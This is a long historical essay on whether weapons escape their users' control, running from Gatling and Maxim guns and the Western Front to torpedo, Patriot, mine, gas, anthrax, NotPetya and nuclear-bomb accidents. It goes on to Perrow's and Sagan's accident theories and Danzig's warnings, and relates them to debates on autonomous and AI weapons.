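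Maxim's first model came closer than its successors to working without a crew. According to Chinn's *Full Automatic Machine Gun Development*, a gunner could set it to any rate down to one shot a minute, and it would keep firing at that rate until the cartridges ran out, even if the gunner was dead. Maxim once set it to the slowest rate for some French officers and left it alone. A young lieutenant asked to see it in action and refused to believe it was already firing. He timed the next shot with his watch, then walked off saying that he had seen it and still didn't believe it. The rate regulator had little military use, and Maxim soon dropped it.

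Even that model only fired where somebody had pointed it. A period description in Kontou, Mills and Menke's *Maxim Machine Gun* explains that a bad cartridge stopped a Maxim because the gun needed recoil to reload. The typical fault therefore stopped the gun from firing, unlike the fault in the automatic anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007.

### Gatling's letter and the size of armies

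In a letter of June 15, 1877, Gatling explained why he had invented his gun. He was writing to Lizzie Jarvis, whom Civil War Guns' *The Gatling Gun* (2018) identifies as a niece of the gunmaker Samuel Colt's widow. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead. Most of the dead had died of sickness. He thought that a fast enough gun would let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred," so that armies could be much smaller and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

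Gatling wrote the letter in 1877, when he had guns to sell, though people often quote it as if he had written it in 1861. Ten weeks later, after a wave of railway strikes, his company offered guns to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, saying that one Gatling could "clear a street or track, and keep it clear." Harry's Place's *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reproduces the company's letter. Delahanty (2015), in *Richard Jordan Gatling and His Gun*, accepts the humane motive and adds that Gatling hoped to frighten the enemy into a quick surrender. Gatling's prediction is clear enough to check, even though his motives are uncertain.

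Armies grew much larger after Richard Gatling invented a gun that he hoped would make them smaller. About two million men served in the Union army during the Civil War, and around 65 million served in all the armies of the First World War. But the gun didn't cause most of that growth. The North German states and their allies mobilised more than a million men against France in 1870, before machine guns mattered much to any army, because they had conscription, a large trained reserve and railways to move it. Other European states copied the system over the next forty years while their populations grew. When they mobilised millions of men in 1914, they had very few machine guns. At most, the gun could have raised the demand for men later, by increasing casualties in attacks.

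Gatling's mistake was to treat "battle duty" as a fixed quantity of work. If a gun does the work of a hundred men, its owner can send ninety-nine of them home only if the enemy has no such gun. If both sides have it, each needs as many men as before to match the other, and each man is more dangerous. Gatling also overestimated how many soldiers one man with a machine gun could replace. A Year of War's *Machine Guns* (2018) equates one British gun of 1914 with 40 skilled riflemen, but a section of twelve men, including its officer, served two guns, so each man replaced about seven riflemen.

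Something like the substitution that Gatling imagined eventually happened within units. By early 1918 Britain was short of men, and it cut its infantry brigades from four battalions to three while greatly increasing the number of machine guns in each division. The army kept its firepower with fewer infantry, but it did so because of the shortage, and it didn't send the surplus men home.

### Abroad and at home

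Gatling's idea that a gun could let one man do the fighting of many worked best in colonial wars, where only one side had the gun. In the opening battle of the First Matabele War, in 1893, about 700 men fighting for the British South Africa Company used five Maxim guns to drive off more than 5,000 Ndebele warriors. About 1,500 Ndebele and only a handful of the company's soldiers died, according to OODA Loop's *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready*.

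The best-known case is Omdurman, in Sudan, on September 2, 1898. General Herbert Kitchener had about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops, with the Nile and gunboats behind them. The Khalifa Abdullahi, who ruled the Mahdist state, attacked them across open ground with about 50,000 men, most of whom carried swords and spears. By early afternoon around 11,000 of the Khalifa's men were dead. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and fewer than 400 wounded.

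At Omdurman, Kitchener had 44 Maxims, counting those on the gunboats, but also about 80 artillery pieces and thousands of rifles, and nobody recorded which weapons killed whom. The artillery opened fire long before the Mahdists came within range of the Maxims. Decisions also mattered. Some of the Khalifa's commanders had urged a night attack, which would have made this firepower much less useful. The view of military technology as a tool fits Omdurman well, because an army bought a weapon for a purpose and achieved that purpose, and only the side without the weapon lost control.

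European armies had therefore seen what the gun could do, yet they went to war in 1914 with very few. Britain had two for each infantry battalion of roughly a thousand men. The historian John Ellis gave the most famous explanation in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975). He argued that European officers came largely from the landed classes and saw war as a contest of courage, which the bayonet and the cavalry charge would decide. In his account, they had no place in such a contest for a machine that let a factory worker mow down gentlemen. They were happy to use it on Africans, whom they didn't regard as equals, but learned almost nothing from the results because they didn't consider those wars real.

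This explains why so much experience was wasted, but it probably overstates the role of snobbery. The gun's early critics in America were not aristocrats. James Ripley, the Union army's chief of ordnance, refused to consider it, which Delahanty attributes to a general dislike of change and the poor record of an earlier crank gun. Some doubts about crank guns were reasonable. Chinn recounts that a British officer at a trial of that earlier gun saw the barrel turn red, then nearly white, and drip molten metal from the muzzle.

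According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942), the weight of hand-cranked guns also limited their use on land, but navies used them in great numbers because weight didn't matter on a ship. Naval officers were hardly less class-conscious than army officers, so this counts against Ellis's class-based explanation. Money mattered as well. According to the British official history, the army's School of Musketry asked for six guns per battalion in 1909, and when the government wouldn't pay, the army trained its riflemen to shoot faster instead.

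Germany complicates any account of British backwardness, because its infantry regiments had six machine guns for three battalions, the same ratio as Britain's. But the Germans grouped their guns together from the start, as the Western Front Association's *The Evolution Of The Machine-Gun* points out, and this made a small number of guns more effective.

### The Western Front

The number of machine guns grew quickly during the war. A British division had 24 in 1914, two for each of its twelve battalions, according to Vickers MG's *Infantry Division (The Great War)*. Britain doubled the number in early 1915, and that October it moved the heavy guns into a new Machine Gun Corps. By 1918 each division had a machine-gun battalion with 64 heavy guns, according to The Long, Long Trail's *Battalions of the Machine Gun Corps (Infantry)*. That was about seven for each of the division's nine remaining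 infantry battalions. The infantry had also received the Lewis gun, which one man could carry, and by mid-1918 a battalion had about 36. On September 4, 1918, one battalion's diary recorded an order to have at least 176 of its men fully trained on the Lewis, according to A Year of War's *Wednesday September 4th, 1918*.

The case against the machine gun usually rests on July 1, 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme. The British army suffered 57,470 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead, still the worst day in its history. In the popular account of the battle, lines of men walked slowly towards the machine guns because their generals had learned nothing.

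Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson checked unit records for *The Somme* (2005) and found that most of the men who died in the first attack on the Somme had not been walking in lines. Of the 80 battalions that attacked, 53 had crept into no man's land beforehand and ten more rushed from their own trenches. Only twelve walked forward at a steady pace, and some of those did so because they were following a moving curtain of shellfire.

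Prior and Wilson blame the artillery plan instead. The British had fired about 1.5 million shells in a week, but they spread them over too much ground, and too few were heavy enough to reach deep dugouts. In most places the German machine-gun crews survived, carried their guns up the steps and opened fire. At the southern end of the attack, where French heavy artillery helped, the British took all their objectives even though the defenders there also had machine guns. Machine guns stopped an attack when artillery had failed to silence them. The British had also failed to silence the German artillery, which did much of the killing.

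Over the whole war, shells did more damage than bullets. In a sample of about 212,000 British wounds in the official medical history, shells and mortar bombs caused 59 percent and bullets 39 percent. These figures understate the effect of bullets because they cover only men who lived long enough to reach a medical station. They also combine machine-gun and rifle bullets, whose wounds surgeons could not tell apart. Machine guns must have caused a far higher share of the wounds in an attack over open ground than during months in trenches under shellfire. But even with generous allowances, the machine gun was probably not the main killer of the war.

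The machine gun did not cause the deadlock alone. The trenches appeared in the autumn of 1914, when machine guns were scarce. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, gives the German density on the Marne as 3.5 guns per kilometre of front in 1914 and 31.5 in 1918. The front moved again in 1918 even though the Germans had nine times as many guns per kilometre in that area. On the Eastern Front, armies with the same weapons advanced hundreds of kilometres in 1915 because the front was too long for anyone to hold all of it strongly.

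On the Western Front, the armies were large enough to fill a line from Switzerland to the sea, so neither side could go around the other. Barbed wire held attackers under fire. If they broke in, the defender could bring reserves by train faster than the attacker could walk across ground that his own shells had ruined. The machine gun made all of these obstacles worse for the attacker, and it let a few survivors hold a trench against hundreds. In many places the deadlock depended on it, but an army with only rifles, wire and artillery would also have been very hard to dislodge.

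### How movement came back

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle gives the best-known account of how armies escaped the deadlock. He argues that by 1918 they had worked out a "modern system" of fighting. Attackers gave up long lines and moved in small groups from one piece of cover to the next, while other groups fired to keep the defenders' heads down. Artillery fired short, intense bombardments to stun the defenders rather than destroy every trench. Infantry, artillery and other arms worked closely together so that each covered the others' weaknesses. Defenders learned to spread out in depth and keep reserves well back.

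Biddle's main example from this war is the German offensive of March 21, 1918. The Germans had hardly any tanks, and on most measures the weapons of the day favoured defence. Yet they broke through the British line and advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks. Biddle attributes this largely to how the two sides used their forces. The Germans used the new tactics in their attack, while the British had only begun to organise a defence in depth and kept too many men near the front.

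If this is right, the machine gun made a particular way of fighting deadly but didn't make attack impossible. Light machine guns even helped attackers, because they gave a platoon enough firepower to act by itself. 1914-1918-online says this made infantry tactics more flexible.

But the weapons had changed along with the tactics. By 1918 gunners could hit targets they had never fired at before, because they had better maps and could locate enemy batteries by sound. They also had more gas shells and better fuses, and the British and French had hundreds of tanks. It is hard to say how well the new tactics would have worked with the artillery of 1915. Numbers also mattered in March 1918, since the Germans had brought divisions from Russia and heavily outnumbered the British army they hit hardest. They also attacked in thick fog. When the Allies advanced that autumn, they faced a hungry and exhausted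 enemy.

Armies could move again, but they were also still far from being in control. Germany lost about 240,000 men in the March offensive and won no objective that could end the war, because its troops outran their guns and supplies. The British Empire lost more than 300,000 men in the final hundred days, even though it was winning. Biddle answers the objection about weapons well, since both sides had most of these weapons and some armies still did much better than others. The objections about numbers and exhaustion are harder to answer from this one war.

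### Whether anyone lost control

Crews controlled the gun itself throughout this period. It fired when they chose and stopped when they let go, and they could usually fix it when it failed. If losing control means that a device escapes its user, the machine gun is nearly a counterexample.

Commanders did lose control of operations, in Chin and colleagues' sense of the term. From late 1914 to 1917, generals on the Western Front repeatedly planned breakthroughs that they could not achieve. Later they achieved more modest ones fairly often. They partly regained control of operations even though armies were using the same gun in much greater numbers.

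The machine gun only partly explains why the war lasted so long. Most governments that went to war in 1914 had hoped to win quickly, and firepower of every kind ended that hope. They could still have negotiated, but each preferred to keep fighting. For thirty years after Maxim invented his gun, armies bought only a few and suffered little for it. Competition between states forced them to adopt it in large numbers only once they were fighting each other, when no army could safely stay at two guns per battalion while its enemy had ten times as many.

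Much of this history can be explained without claiming that the technology escaped control. Gatling made a bad prediction. The officers who expected a short war of movement were also wrong, and they were slow to learn from their mistakes. These are ordinary failings, and possible remedies include more realistic exercises and officers who can report bad news.

The best case for calling this a loss of control, and not just a failed prediction, comes from what happened after an attack had begun. On July 1, 1916, commanders several kilometres behind the front had no portable radios. Shellfire cut their telephone wires, and messengers took hours or never arrived. At Beaumont-Hamel, where the first waves had failed, a divisional commander mistook a German flare for a signal of success and sent in more troops. About 800 men of the Newfoundland Regiment went forward, and only 68 answered the roll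 call the next day. Even a general who had predicted the effect of machine guns perfectly would have had to guess what was happening, so he could not have reliably adjusted his orders to events.

"Slow learning" is a better explanation, since armies did learn a way around the problem: they let junior officers and sergeants, who could see the enemy, decide what to do. This gave generals less control over the details of an attack but more over its result. However, an army could learn quickly and still lose control if the enemy learned just as fast. When attackers improved their bombardments, defenders thinned out their front trenches and held men back to counterattack, so a method that worked in spring could fail by autumn.

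"Loss of control" is therefore a useful description of operations for about three years, but the machine gun wasn't necessarily what escaped control. Shellfire cut the wires, and the lack of radio mattered at least as much as the gun. The gun made it deadlier when a commander didn't know what was happening, because a battalion sent to the wrong place could be destroyed in minutes.

### The machine gun in arguments about AI

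Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He called the Gatling gun a cautionary tale for such weapons in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. The gun's inventor hoped it would put fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but "the opposite happened", with huge casualties in the trenches once machine guns had matured. Scharre therefore doubts that robots will take people out of danger.

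This history is too simple, because artillery killed more people than the machine gun did, and conscription did more to enlarge the armies. But Scharre's two other reasons don't depend on Gatling. Long-range communications are hard to protect in war, so people may have to control robots from close to the front. He also thinks that wars end when people have suffered enough, and that losing machines won't have the same effect. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article on unmanned war, similarly argues that human suffering has the greatest effect on political will, and that major wars will still need large numbers of soldiers.

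Others use the gun in much the same way. HKS Student Policy Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning (Some Of) The Wrong Lessons* opens with Gatling to warn against drawing quick conclusions from the war in Ukraine. Dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* lists him with Alfred Nobel, Mikhail Kalashnikov and other inventors whose work turned out differently from what they had hoped. The list can't show how common such disappointment is, because it leaves out inventors who got what they wanted. The essay never mentions AI, but a reader commented that it felt like it was about AI.

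The article reposted by OODA Loop draws the opposite lesson from the gun. It takes the Maxim's success against the Ndebele as a sign of what AI weapons will do to unprepared armies. On this reading, armies were wrong to neglect the machine gun and should now adopt AI faster. Scharre (2026) similarly complains that today's Pentagon has slow bureaucracies and military cultures that resist uncomfortable change, a criticism Ellis could also have made of armies in 1910.

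*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The same institution can make both mistakes. Gatling promised too much for the machine gun in the 1860s, and generals expected too little of it in 1914. The US Navy expected too much of an electromagnetic rail gun, which it cancelled in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. AI may already be another case of overestimation, since Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that AI-aided air power failed in the war with Iran, as strategic bombing often had before.

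The comparison between machine guns and AI weapons is weakest on control. When Maxim was improving his gun, a British general told him not to be satisfied until soldiers could take it apart, examine it and clean it with their bare hands. Nobody can do that with a large AI model. Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, warns that people may soon be unable to understand the AI weapons they are developing. The machine gun's effects on armies surprised people, but soldiers could still understand how it worked. An AI weapon could surprise people both by its effects and by how it works, and unlike a Maxim gun, it could choose what to attack.

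Armies may also have less time to learn about autonomous weapons than they had with the machine gun, which hardly changed during the four years of the war. Even then, they needed most of those years. Scharre expects that fighting between machines may eventually become too fast for people to intervene. Developers can also change a weapon's software overnight, so lessons from one battle may not apply to the next.

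Autonomous drones would come much closer than the machine gun did to Gatling's idea of one man doing the work of a hundred. A machine gun needed about six men, and every extra gun needed six more. Scharre points out that most drones in Ukraine still need a pilot each, but that with enough autonomy one person could launch a hundred, and that copying software costs almost nothing. Whether armies would then shrink still depends on what the enemy has.

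## Weapons that act against the people using them

The Maxim gun posed little danger to its own crew, but other weapons have killed the people who fired them, or people who came across them after the war. In these cases, the claim that military technology escapes control is most literal and easiest to check, because such incidents usually leave wreckage and casualties and lead to an official inquiry.

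A weapon can work against its users' wishes in at least four ways:

- It malfunctions and does something its designers never meant it to do.
- It works as designed, but in a situation that the designers or the crew misjudged.
- It stays dangerous after the user has left or had second thoughts.
- Its effects spread beyond the target, as gas, germs and computer code can.

Many accidents combine two of these, but the remedies differ. A stronger part can prevent a malfunction, but it won't protect a fisherman from a mine that is working properly.

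### A torpedo and a gun

In October 1944, off the coast of China, the American submarine *Tang* fired the last of its 24 torpedoes at a transport ship it had already crippled. Twenty-two of the others had hit enemy ships, and the crew had checked this one carefully. It curved left, broke the surface and circled back toward the submarine. The captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered emergency speed and threw the rudder over, but according to Submarine Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Tang (SS 306)*, this only moved the hit from the middle of the boat to the stern. The torpedo struck about 20 seconds after the crew began to dodge, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Tang (SS-306)*. Seventy-eight men died, and the nine survivors spent the rest of the war as prisoners.

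The exact fault is unknown because nobody could examine the torpedo afterwards, though a jammed rudder would explain it. Another American submarine, the *Tullibee*, had almost certainly sunk itself in the same way seven months earlier. Engineers addressed this kind of failure by fitting later torpedoes with devices that shut them down if they turned back towards the firing ship.

A twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded more than a dozen on October 12, 2007, at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground. It swung sideways during a live-fire exercise and fired along a line of other guns. By one defence analyst's account, the burst lasted a fraction of a second, too short for anyone to reach a switch. The crew had apparently been working the gun by hand, and the official inquiry blamed a small pin that sheared in the mechanism for switching between hand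 and motor control. The gun also had a computerised mode for tracking aircraft, and early press reports described a robot running amok. People still cite the accident as a warning about killer robots, though it better illustrates the danger of mechanical failure.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and computers identify aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. No one was hurt. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) reports that the army then ordered the batteries taken off automatic mode, but a misunderstood order led one unit to switch it back on. About a week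 after the F-16 incident, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In the Tornado's case, the system largely did what its designers had built it to do. The computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Iraq fired very few missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that errs towards shooting is much more dangerous to its own side when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

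The Patriot also had trouble with the signals that aircraft send to identify themselves as friendly. Crews had seen this in training, and pilots disliked flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. A Pentagon advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. In the F/A-18's case, *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes a different problem: when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track.

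The army could regain control by changing orders, and later software and training. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in war. Three deaths are few for an invasion, but they resulted from very little use of these modes.

### Mines that outlast their war

Sea mines can break loose without any mistake by a computer or a crew. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two navies anchored 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, in northern China. A US Navy memorandum in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906) describes how they got loose. Rust and the movement of the water wore through the mooring chains, particularly in winter storms. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather,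 but if it broke near the seabed, the weight of the chain held the mine just under the surface, out of sight.

In September 1905, the month the Russo-Japanese War ended, an American squadron passed about five miles off the Shantung Promontory. An hour later, a merchant steamer on the same course struck a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. A memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines had destroyed off China, including seven that belonged to Japan or Russia, the countries that had laid the mines. China told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907).

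The convention adopted by the conference, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The U.S. Navy had wanted to ban floating mines outright because it expected endless argument over what counted as a limited time for them to remain dangerous. But it thought it "highly impolitic" to ban all mines, which were a cheap way to defend a long coast.

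The rule was better than the treaty's terms for applying it. States whose mines didn't comply only had to convert them as soon as possible, and the treaty applied to a war only if every belligerent had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's later history, finds that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law.

Mines have again drifted into shipping lanes during Russia's war in Ukraine, and Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey set up a joint task force in 2024 to clear them. Hiru News' *Black Sea NATO states step up naval defences* reports that the force has neutralised more than 150 floating mines, but this is hard to reconcile with Turkey's figures in Daily Sabah (2026), which list 275 suspicious objects of all kinds and only 29 neutralised. Explosive boats that lose their radio link pose a similar danger. Bulgaria's navy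 commander said in July 2026 that drifting mines had become rarer and that incidents with uncrewed boats were increasing. Some of these boats had gone out of control while still carrying explosives, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Navy Reports Fewer Drifting Mines in Black Sea* (2026), and Bulgaria had destroyed three.

### Gas, spores and code

Early on September 25, 1915, near the French town of Loos, the British army prepared to use poison gas for the first time. Its engineers had 5,100 cylinders of chlorine in the front trenches and needed a wind to carry the gas to the Germans. General Douglas Haig, who commanded the attack, had an aide light a cigarette, saw the smoke drift toward the German lines and gave the order. The air then fell still. A staff officer telephoned to ask whether there was time to stop the release, and General Hubert Gough, a corps commander, replied that an order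 couldn't reach the front in time.

In places the gas blew back into the British trenches. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* counts 2,632 British gas casualties, of whom seven died. These were a small part of British losses at Loos, which came to more than 50,000 men according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos*. In other places the gas reached the German lines and helped the British break in. The danger passed when the gas thinned out. Armies later put most of their gas into shells, which released it near the enemy and depended much less on the wind.

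On April 2, 1979, a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. In the early 1990s, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson plotted where the victims had been that day. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending up to four kilometres downwind of the laboratory. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet programme, later gave a second-hand account in which a worker removed a clogged filter and the next shift started work without replacing it.

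Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Doctors gave patients antibiotics, the authorities vaccinated people in the area, and the deaths stopped within about two months. The outbreak was much easier to contain because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. If the laboratory had leaked smallpox, which the Soviet programme also worked on, vaccinating one district might not have been enough.

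Computer code can be contagious, like smallpox and unlike anthrax. On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to plant NotPetya, which was disguised as ransomware but wiped computers. It copied itself from machine to machine without further commands. It spread through the global networks of companies with offices in Ukraine and reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It rebuilt its network using one intact copy of key data, held on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the code arrived.

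Whether Russia lost control of NotPetya depends on what its officers wanted. If they meant to damage only Ukraine, they failed badly. But they spread it through software that foreign companies in Ukraine also used, so they may not have cared where the damage stopped. The US National Security Agency more clearly lost control of EternalBlue, a hacking tool it had built for its own use. Unknown people stole and published the tool, and Russia used it to help NotPetya spread.

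### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. When a system is also tightly coupled, one step follows another quickly, leaving little chance to stop or try something else.

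Small faults occur in every system. Perrow argued that in a complex system, a few of them will sometimes combine in ways the operators don't understand, and that in a tightly coupled one, the trouble spreads before they can work it out. Complexity also requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central rules that everyone follows immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were built into the system, though he expected them to be rare.

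Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to. Suppose a weapon has three safety devices and each fails once in a hundred accidents. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million accidents. But if one accident in a thousand involves a fire hot enough to disable all three, the chance of total failure rises to about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth device that the same fire would destroy hardly changes it. Safeguards also add parts, which can interact in new ways, and they may encourage people to take more risks.

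Most of the cases above are single failures with a plain cause, such as a rusted chain, a sheared pin or a missing filter, and Perrow did not count these as normal accidents. The false missile tracks in Iraq fit his theory better, because they came from an interaction between radars that were each working properly. Scharre has described the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents, but *Machine Failing* objects that the identification problems were well known before the war and that the false tracks did not contribute to the loss of the Tornado.

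Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. On an American aircraft carrier, young crews launch and land jets within a minute or so of each other, among fuel and bombs, with few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of reporting mistakes without fear of punishment. Officers run routine operations through the hierarchy, but when something goes wrong, the person who best understands the problem takes over, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If this is right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at different times, which answers Perrow's dilemma.

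These "high-reliability organisations" had advantages that armies at war don't have. *Machine Failing* points out that in many of the military operations researchers studied, safety did not have to compete with other goals. Nobody was trying to make the flight deck fail. A Patriot crew has to weigh the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft against the risk of letting an enemy missile through.

*Machine Failing* adds that both theories start too late, because they concentrate on systems already in service. One study of military aviation mishaps traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, long before any crew used the equipment. American defence contractors have usually written software in a fixed sequence, with soldiers trying it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The engineering psychologist John Hawley said an insect could change the settings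 on an early Patriot control panel by landing on it. His tests had shown the problem, but the army had already paid for the panel and fielded it.

The theory also fits an incident in 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary numbers can't express exactly, and so lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, it was off by about 0.34 seconds, enough time for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres. The radar therefore searched for the missile in the wrong place. The battery's crew hadn't been careless. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it.

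### Two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the Berkeley one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected this to be a hard test for Perrow, since the United States had kept thousands of these weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. The Berkeley theory predicted that the archives would show few close calls and officials who learned from them. Sagan found many dangerous incidents, including several nuclear false alarms, and officials who often hid them or blamed someone junior.

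A crash in Greenland in January 1968 showed how a precaution could create a danger. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. A fire broke out on board after a crew member left foam cushions near a heating vent, and the aircraft crashed on the ice a few miles from the radar. One man died, and the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. A nuclear explosion would have destroyed the base that was supposed to warn of a Soviet attack, and commanders might have mistaken the accident for such an attack.

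Seven years earlier, on the night of January 23–24, 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. Three of its eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that normally follow a deliberate release, but a safety switch that the crew would have had to turn stayed on "safe". Parker Jones, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. The second bomb hit a field at high speed, and searchers found its switch showing "armed", probably because the impact had moved it. Its parachute hadn't opened, and other parts of the firing sequence were incomplete. The air force never dug out all of that bomb and bought the right to stop anyone digging there.

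The Goldsboro accident is evidence for both views. The switch's designers could fairly say that it worked. But the bomb was supposed to have several independent safeguards, and the break-up of one aircraft defeated most of them together.

La Porte's 1994 reply to Sagan, "A Strawman Speaks Up", denied that the Berkeley group had ever promised near-perfect safety. Perrow's theory is also hard to test if every close call counts as support and the absence of disaster counts as luck. The Pentagon's public list of serious American nuclear weapons accidents offers some evidence. It has 32 from 1950 to 1980, and only one happened after 1968, when the air force stopped flying bombers on routine alert with nuclear weapons aboard. People greatly reduced the danger, but largely by giving up the risky activity, which is what Perrow recommended.

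### Danzig's prediction

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, extended this argument to new technology in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The American military seeks superiority over its rivals to deter attacks, but Danzig argues that deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because nobody intends them. New technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are complex and opaque, so the military should expect accidents, unplanned interactions and sabotage. Rivals will soon copy whatever works, and many will be less careful. Danzig concludes that the pursuit of superiority will probably increase these risks, and that the national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

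In the report, Danzig judges keeping a human in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit," for practical reasons. Missile defence operators see a screen, not the missile itself, and if the computer that recommends firing also supplies the picture, the person approving the shot isn't an independent check. Breaking Defense describes an AI system that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. The operator could catch the error only with another source of information and enough time to use it, and the Tornado's crew died because both were lacking.

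Danzig thought the military could reduce these risks. He wanted it to plan for failure when designing systems, rehearse recovery, and share information about accidents with opponents, because an escaped pathogen or computer virus would threaten everyone.

Events since 2018 have supported part of this. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's investigators said that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator couldn't reach his superiors and fired anyway. He controlled the decision to fire, but that didn't prevent the mistake because his equipment gave him false information. In 2025 Reuters reported that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had run into it and vaulted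 over its deck, after software faults and human error.

None of this proves that seeking superiority makes accidents more likely overall. A forecast that a large military will have some accidents is almost certain to come true, and Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. The theft of EternalBlue is stronger evidence for the claim about rivals, though it happened before Danzig wrote.

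His advice to prepare for failure has since gained support, mostly in civilian policy. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency plans for cases where people fail to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites recent legal texts that address loss of control, including a California law and a US Senate bill.

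### Tracing each case to a decision

A defender of the tool framing can point to a person's choice behind every one of these cases. Navies bought mines that stayed live when their chains broke, though the US Navy said in 1906 that safer ones "certainly can be made". Haig gave the order at Loos. Officials tolerated the Patriot's identification problems for years, and Russian officers released code that copied itself. This reply is true, and it is useful because most of the fixes came from people who treated the accident as a problem with somebody's design. Anyone who had called the weapons uncontrollable would have had less reason to look for a fix.

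It is less useful for assigning blame. The US government wrote in 1906 that nobody could establish responsibility for a drifting mine "in any particular case", since both navies had laid thousands and the sea had mixed them up. The Patriot's faults resulted from nearly twenty years of decisions by contractors, officials and officers, many of which probably looked reasonable at the time. Inquiries also tend to stop too early. *Machine Failing* notes that the boards investigating military accidents usually consist of operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, and that the official report on USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, never mentions the company that developed its combat system.

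The reply also leaves out what happened after the decision. Within minutes of the order, Haig's staff wanted to stop the gas and couldn't. O'Kane could see the torpedo circling back towards his boat and had about 20 seconds to get out of its way. After Japan and Russia made peace, their mines kept sinking ships, including their own. In Chin and colleagues' terms, these people still had a goal but no longer had any means of reaching it. They had lost control, even if someone's earlier choice caused the loss.

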